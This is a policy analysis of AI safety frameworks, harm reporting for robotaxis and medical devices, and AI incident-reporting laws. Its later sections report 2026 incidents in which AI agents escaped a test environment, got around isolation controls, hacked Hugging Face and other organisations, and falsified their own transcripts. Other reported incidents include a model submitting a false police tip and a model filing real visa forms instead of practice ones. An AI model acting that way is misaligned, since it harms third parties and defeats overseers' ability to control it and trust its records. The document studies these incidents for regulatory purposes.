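Unlike Volkswagen, which couldn't change the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, AI developers write the limits that they test themselves against, and they revise them often. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy of 2023 committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The rewrite of February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for everybody. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that they all have adequate protections and it does not. It may pause in other circumstances, but hasn't promised to.

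The timing of some smaller revisions invites suspicion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect a model against theft by sophisticated insiders. In May 2026 Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological weapons, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. In July it changed the threshold for automated research, four months before announcing that it had met that threshold.

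Anthropic published a reason for each change. In 2025, for example, it argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that an employee stealing the model would add little to that danger. That is plausible. A company learns most about whether a threshold makes sense when a model gets close to it, but this is also when a strict threshold burdens the company most. An outsider who sees only the old and new wording can't tell whether the company fixed a mistake or made the rule easier to meet for its own benefit.

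OpenAI has loosened a firm limit too. It had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but dropped this promise in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2025). It now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra after rating the model "critical" for cyberattacks, its highest level. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it wouldn't necessarily have prevented Astra's release, but it would have required OpenAI to state publicly that the remaining risk was no more than medium.

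California's SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document that it said explained how its practices fit the law (OpenAI, 2026). There it committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the published results for any of OpenAI's major models since then. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control.

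The dispute is over a promise that OpenAI made voluntarily. A regulator has less to enforce when a developer's thresholds are vague than when they are precise, so the law gives developers a reason to keep them vague. Developers can also revise their policies. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023.

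### Could developers share a single yardstick?

A common measure would make it harder for any one company to change the threshold at which safeguards apply. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

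Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Calculating perplexity is automatic, takes little compute, needs no panel of experts, and doesn't depend on whether the model complies with a dangerous request. Unlike a count of training compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms.

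Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to work with others on it, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning trains a model to complete tasks, not to predict text. A developer that had reached the agreed limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use its compute for reinforcement learning instead. The model's perplexity might barely change while it became much better at research or hacking, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1-high suggests.

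A developer could game perplexity simply by changing how its model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with a natural logarithm of −40, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. Their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0, although they predict the passage equally well. Developers could fix this by measuring per character rather than per token, but they would also have to agree on the passages, keep them secret, and make sure no model had seen them in training.

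Even a perfect perplexity limit would not show which danger a model poses. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in biology if one developer had removed the relevant papers from its training data. A shared limit could set the point at which every developer starts testing, which each now largely decides for itself. It couldn't replace the biology tests or determine how good the safeguards must be once a model fails them.

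## What does harm reporting for cars and medical devices catch, and how late?

Even a developer's best tests can't show everything that will happen once the public uses a system. Two American regulators already collect reports of what goes wrong in public use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of crashes involving automated cars since 2021. The FDA receives reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, hundreds of which use AI. Both reporting systems depend on outcome triggers and have run long enough to show where such triggers fail.

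### Which crashes count

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers only the manufacturers and operators that the agency names. The order treats automated driving systems differently from "Level 2" driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed together, but the driver has to pay attention throughout.

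A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver right before impact. An operator may also have to report a crash in which its car hit nothing, such as when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and causes two other cars to collide.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
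|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow-away | Report within 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly report, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

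The deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash, not from the crash itself. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Failing to report fully and on time can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies used to have to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. The June 2025 amendment extended the first deadline to five days and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and usually lets one company report a crash for all the companies involved. In most of the minor crashes that no longer have to be reported, another vehicle hit the robotaxi. Regulators lose little by ignoring most of these, but repeated crashes of this kind may mean that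 a robotaxi is braking in ways other drivers don't expect.

### From reports to recalls

NHTSA can use crash reports as evidence in an investigation. A report alone doesn't oblige anyone to fix the car, but if the agency finds a safety defect, it can require a recall. For automated cars, a recall is often a software update.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* follows one case from investigation to recall. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. The company's cars had moved into lanes that other vehicles were using, failed to slow for stopped traffic and hit objects that partly blocked the road. On 20 August the agency received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, all of which were due to have new software by the end of the month.

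Only one of the 16 crashes hurt anybody, and that injury was minor. A rule that covered only injuries would have given NHTSA a single case, so the low threshold made the pattern visible. But the injury happened in December 2025, about eight months before the recall. The reporting deadline accounts for very little of that delay, most of which passed while crashes accumulated and NHTSA investigated them.

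The crash-reporting order doesn't require reports of dangerous driving, such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance, when it causes no crash. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix by the robotaxi company Waymo had worked, because reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued. The investigation covered nearly 2,900 vehicles. In July, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026), the head of NHTSA had told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles.

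NHTSA could act anyway because its power to investigate defects doesn't depend on the crash order, and people outside the companies can bring it evidence. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits in school zones. Sixteen days later it opened a review covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries. The review only decides whether to grant the petition, but it started before anyone was hurt, and the crash order could not have prompted a review that early.

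### Why the company with the most crashes may be the safest

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that it hasn't adjusted the crash counts for the amount of driving.

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes in a year and company B reports 10. If A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove 1 million, A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 10, so A's crash rate was one-fifth of B's even though it reported four times as many crashes. A rate is also less reliable when it comes from fewer miles. If B had driven only 100,000 miles and had one crash, its rate would still be 10 per million, but a company as safe as A would have at least one crash over that distance about 18% of the time.

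Mileage would make the comparison much fairer, though not entirely fair, since a mile in a crowded city centre is harder than a mile on an empty motorway. When NHTSA opened its investigation, Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That is the right measure, but nobody can check Avride's claim from the crash reports.

Crash counts for driver assistance also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes, since most of these cars belong to private owners. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others record little, so their manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. If two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, and the first learns of 95 through its cars' data connections while the second learns of 30 through complaints, the first will look about three times as dangerous because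 it collects better data. A manufacturer could game the count by collecting less.

### Cruise leaves out the worst part

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still ran her over, then stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

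Cruise met its one-day deadline but left the dragging out of its report. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what happened on 3 October. In a morning video call, Cruise employees gave NHTSA a summary that omitted the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. Cruise gave the agency a copy of the video the same day, then filed a written report whose account stopped before the dragging.

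The ten-day report also omitted the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the first report to describe it arrived on 3 November, 32 days after the crash. NHTSA said it found the omission by watching the video, which it had requested from the company (quoted in SFist (2024)). A regulator that collected only written descriptions might have taken much longer to find out.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's licence, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). The penalties for its reporting came about a year later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November, it admitted providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise also found that four earlier reports, all about low-speed crashes, lacked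 necessary details.

These fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing permission to operate probably mattered far more. The settlement also required Cruise to report every 90 days how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they drove in each zip code, along with software updates and known traffic violations. This requirement drew less notice, but it may be the most useful part of the settlement for designing other rules. NHTSA obtained these figures from one company because of its misconduct, and having them from every company would make their crash reports comparable.

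### Reports and recalls for medical AI

Device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and about malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again, generally within 30 days of learning of them. The malfunction category includes near misses. Hospitals must also report some events, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily.

By July 2023 the FDA had authorised 691 AI devices. By November 2024 its database held 489 adverse-event reports about only 36 of them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers recalled 14 of those 36 devices (39%), compared with 26 of the other 655 (4%), so an adverse-event report is a useful warning. But nearly two-thirds of the recalled devices had no such report, so problems usually came to light in some other way.

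In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

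About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure. The figure partly reflects how new many AI devices are, since a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall. But an estimate that adjusts for this still shows that first recalls were most frequent in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, 3.1% in the next two years combined, and 1.7% in the two years after that.

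Manufacturers can get 510(k) clearance without testing a device prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device. If 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of otherwise similar unvalidated devices would have one at that ratio. The researchers suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless later data confirm that the device works.

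Testing may plausibly prevent recalls, but this study can't establish that it does. A careful company may both test its devices and build them better, and some companies may have done tests that don't appear in the FDA's public summaries. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and such updates could be a large share of the repairs for AI.

The exposure problem also affects these recall figures. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be one reason. Their devices may also be more widely used. A scanner used in 1,000 hospitals gives people many more chances to find a fault than a scanner used in 10, and the analysis didn't adjust for use.

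### Failures that look like ordinary mistakes

An air bag deployment is hard to overlook, but many AI failures in medicine don't stand out. Suppose a program that reads scans normally misses 10% of cancers, but starts missing 20% after the hospital buys a new scanner. If 50 of the hospital's patients have cancer in a year, the program misses 10 of them instead of 5.

Each missed cancer looks like the ones everyone expected the program to miss, so no doctor has an obvious malfunction to report. Some of the cancers won't be found for months or years. Even if the hospital counted perfectly, a program that was working normally would miss 10 or more of 50 cancers about 2% of the time, so that result would be suspicious but not conclusive. Ten such hospitals together would have 100 misses where 50 were expected, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Detecting this kind of failure depends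 on pooling results and following up the patients the program cleared, because waiting for complaints won't reveal it.

Harm reporting also depends on knowing the normal rate. Only 24% of the public summaries for the 691 devices gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether 10 misses are too many.

Some problems with AI devices have nothing to do with AI. Manufacturers have recalled devices on the FDA's AI list because a probe handle might crack or because grease left marks on images of the head. A simple count of reports or recalls therefore includes faults like these, and it also misses some of the errors that a regulator of AI most wants to find.

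Under-reporting makes the counts even harder to interpret. If people report 5% of the harmful errors they could report, 20 reports represent 400 errors. If a hospital then trains its staff and the share rises to 10%, its reports will double even if the number of errors stays the same. A rise in reports can mean that care got worse or that staff reported more of the errors, and the database alone won't show which.

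### Adverse-event reports for general-purpose AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for general-purpose AI models in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, in fields such as drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. They argue that regulators know much less than developers about what goes wrong, can't predict most of it, and lack the staff for extensive licensing or audits. Collecting reports is comparatively cheap, and a company has less discretion when it reports an actual event than when it assesses its own risks.

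Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring the main developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. Because voluntary systems tend to miss many events, a company that reported promptly and openly would get some protection from punishment, unless it had been wilfully negligent. Aviation has long done something similar by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Cruise wouldn't have qualified for protection, because it reported promptly but not openly.

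Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge four difficulties, the most basic of which is the lack of base rates. A hundred reports of a chatbot giving dangerous advice about medicines would be alarming if it had answered 10,000 questions on the subject, but much less so if it had answered 100 million. Base rates should be easier to get for AI than for driver assistance, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can count its use. But the company would have to sort conversations by subject, which is less exact than reading an odometer and raises privacy questions. The Cruise settlement suggests asking for usage figures from the beginning instead of waiting until a company has broken the rules.

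Recognising an event is harder. The crash order works as well as it does partly because police, passengers and passers-by can see a crash and contradict the company's account. The user may be the only witness to a chatbot conversation. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness, and someone who used a model to plan a crime won't report it. Gailmard and colleagues recommend clear criteria and simple forms, which would help only people who already suspect that something went wrong.

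A new system would also have to fit with existing ones. Under the proposal, a failure in a medical device would go to the FDA, for example, and agencies could share reports that concern more than one of them. Starting with a short list would direct attention to severe and sometimes speculative dangers, and leave established problems such as bias mostly to voluntary reports. Individual reports are also poorly suited to detecting bias, because one rejected applicant can't see the pattern that a comparison of selection rates would reveal.

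Reports are useful only if someone can act on them. NHTSA's crash data are useful because the agency can investigate a pattern and require a recall. Gailmard and colleagues think that existing agencies already have enough authority over many AI risks, and that Congress would learn from the reports where that authority is insufficient. Even if an agency had clear power to order a recall, its effect would depend on how the developer distributes the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, faster than any carmaker could repair a fleet. But if the company has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded, though it can release a corrected version.

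## Which AI incidents must be reported, and which have slipped through?

Some AI developers already have a legal duty to report serious incidents, but the duty is new and seldom applies. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires them too, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. The first real test of these laws came in 2026, when AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems.

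### What the laws count as an incident

In AGORA's text of SB 53, there are four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to bring it out doesn't count.

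A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision.

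Under these conditions, an AI agent could escape control and destroy $900 million worth of data without anyone having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer.

A developer usually has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the Office of Emergency Services need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the developer learns more later, it can choose whether to amend the report.

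Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. The two measures will therefore bring some reports in sooner but add few new ones.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

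- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The article doesn't set a deadline in days. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

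The European list is broader than California's in some respects, since a single death can be enough to require a report, whatever the model was doing. But of the categories in the two laws, only California's fourth can apply before anyone is harmed.

### How California narrowed its list

An earlier, broader version of California's bill, from July 2025, would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not it led to harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

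| Event | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception to subvert the developer's controls | Unless it happens in a test meant to elicit it | The same, but it must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
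| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |

By September, legislators had limited some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended.

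Legislators also exempted models below the compute threshold from reporting, even when the developer had trained larger ones. Only the change to the casualty figure for a catastrophe widened the reporting requirement, and officials probably wouldn't need a report to learn of a catastrophe that killed 50 people. The changes mostly removed reports that could have warned officials of something they didn't already know.

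### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills, the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*). About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them went on to join the attack. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and some falsified the transcripts of their own work.

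OpenAI announced the breach itself. California officials decided that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording of the law makes that decision easy to understand:

- **Stolen weights and loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury.
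- **Catastrophic harm.** An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list of dangerous conduct, but nothing made public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.
- **Deception.** This is the closest match, because agents falsified transcripts in a test of hacking, not of honesty. But OpenAI would have had to conclude that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July 2025 bill had no such condition on deception, so the falsified transcripts alone would probably have required a report. LawAI argues in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that developers cannot make this judgement about catastrophic risk with any confidence. A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident has an obvious incentive not to.

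It was also unclear whether the law applied at all, because public data don't confirm whether the model mainly responsible had crossed SB 53's compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024.

### Why the EU received a report

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch show how uncertain its duty to do so was. The notification therefore doesn't establish that the European law worked where the Californian one failed.

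The first difficulty is the definition. Of the four results it lists, only serious harm to property plausibly fits, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. California's law expressly includes intangible property. Legislators wrote the European definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as CV screeners. They added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT but never adapted the definition.

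The European Commission has tried to fix this through its guidelines, which treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment. The guidelines also mention "self-exfiltration", where the model itself does the copying, so the category apparently covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

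The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, supports the same conclusion. Signatories promise to report if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines bind a court, but both still matter because only the Commission enforces these rules, and it plans to follow its guidelines.

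The second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the internal model behind most of the attack, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch consider Sol's involvement the more natural basis for the report. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, a useful report also had to describe the internal model.

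So the clearest argument that European rules required a report depended on non-binding guidance and on the involvement of a model that OpenAI happened to release that month. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the break-in, even though the harm to the victim would have been the same.

The AI Office considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, so in October it asked OpenAI for more information about Hugging Face and asked Anthropic about the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report and adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to such cases. The Office has been able to enforce these rules since August, and it used that power to question Anthropic whether or not Anthropic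 had been required to report.

### How long other incidents stayed hidden

The Hugging Face breach became public within weeks. Other incidents from the same summer took months.

| Incident | When it happened | How others found out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI announced it in July and notified the EU | Less than a month |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers published their findings on 11 September | Four months |
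| Australian health portal | June 2026 | OpenAI told the government in September, a month after discovering the breach | Three months |
| False police tip | July 2026 | Anthropic detected and reported it | Two months |
| US visa applications | May and August 2026 | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October | Up to five months before the public knew |

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI, however, wrote that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

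A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report another case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the European reporting duty narrowly, and the Act's definition allows that interpretation.

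**The Australian breach** involved a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The government heard about the breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

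Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam and nobody was hurt, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The visa applications came about in a similar way. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete applications, and the department processed none of them.

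Google was also slow to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

These delays include both the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell somebody. In the Australian case, the breach went unnoticed for roughly two months, and OpenAI then waited another month. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of that last month, but it wouldn't have sped up discovery because the clock starts only once the company notices the breach. A shorter deadline may even discourage companies from looking for incidents.

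None of these cases clearly met the definition in the state laws, and US federal law mostly didn't cover them either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, and that all 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no leak, no effect on investors and no harm to consumers.

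After the visa applications came to light, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices.

### Reporting events instead of injuries

OpenAI was the first major developer to ask California for a stronger law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Under this definition, an incident can be serious without causing harm, but only if it involves the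 kind of danger that had just embarrassed OpenAI.

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September asked state officials for proposals by 16 November, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover various kinds of loss of control and the incidents that large developers had recently disclosed.

LawAI wrote its recommendations in response. It would make four events reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone suffers harm:

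- someone accesses, changes or copies out the weights of an unreleased model without permission
- a model gets around its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption

Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage would also count if a model materially contributed to them through weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control or automated AI research. A frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation, without new legislation.

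The table applies the existing rules and the two proposals to four of the cases, assuming each model was large enough for the law to cover. Officials have ruled only on the Hugging Face case, under SB 53, so the other answers are likely readings of the public facts.

| Incident | SB 53 today | EU Act with the Commission's guidance | OpenAI's proposal | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
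| RubyGems | Probably not | Unclear | Perhaps, because of the alleged attempts to steal credentials | Probably |
| Australian health portal | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | No | Only if the model got around a control, or as a near miss |

The police tip is the hardest incident to classify because it did almost no damage and involved no hacking. It is worth knowing about because a model's action affected a real murder inquiry and its developer didn't notice for weeks. A reporting rule based on security breaches wouldn't cover it.

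### What should count as a near miss?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes covering near misses the first of its seven recommendations. It also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the cases above began. The argument for including near misses is that they are more frequent than disasters and can have the same causes. If agents escape a test environment, the flaw that let them out is the same whether they attack a hospital or find nothing worth attacking.

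Defining a near miss is harder. If a model tries a password, fails and stops, the security control has worked, and few people would want a report each time. Bastians and Herbosch would include a near miss only if it indicates a material increase in the model's systemic risk. That test excludes the failed password attempt, but it relies on much the same judgement that LawAI criticises in California's deception category.

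LawAI proposes combining the list of observable events with a catch-all. Developers would also report near misses, and anything else they believe matters for public safety, public health or national security. LawAI is right that this creates little legal uncertainty, because the test is what the developer believes. But a developer that doesn't want to report can decide that nothing important happened, just as New York employers could decide that the city's hiring law didn't cover them. Regulators would have to rely mostly on the list, because the catch-all would mainly help developers who already wanted to report.

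Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that extends beyond frontier developers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the models' developers might never hear of it, in which case a duty that applied only to them would produce no report. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Outsiders made the RubyGems incident public, which suggests that this route deserves more attention.

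### Detecting incidents and keeping the evidence

A broader definition would do little about incidents that nobody notices. Newsom's order mentions AI agents that had worked to hack other companies "in some instances undetected for months". LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid its duties by not looking for them.

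Developers would also have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. GovAI similarly wants rules on which data to keep, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. In the RubyGems dispute, for example, outside researchers say that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw, and OpenAI says it can't confirm this. Complete records of what each agent did could settle the dispute, provided the agents couldn't tamper with them, as some did with their transcripts in the Hugging Face attack.

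A company can also leave important facts out of its own report, as Cruise did with the worst part of its crash. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. GovAI says that such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

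LawAI's plan would let the Office of Emergency Services investigate incidents itself. It could demand records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. At present, the office can review the developer's short statement, but SB 53 gives it no power to require a technical investigation or a second report.

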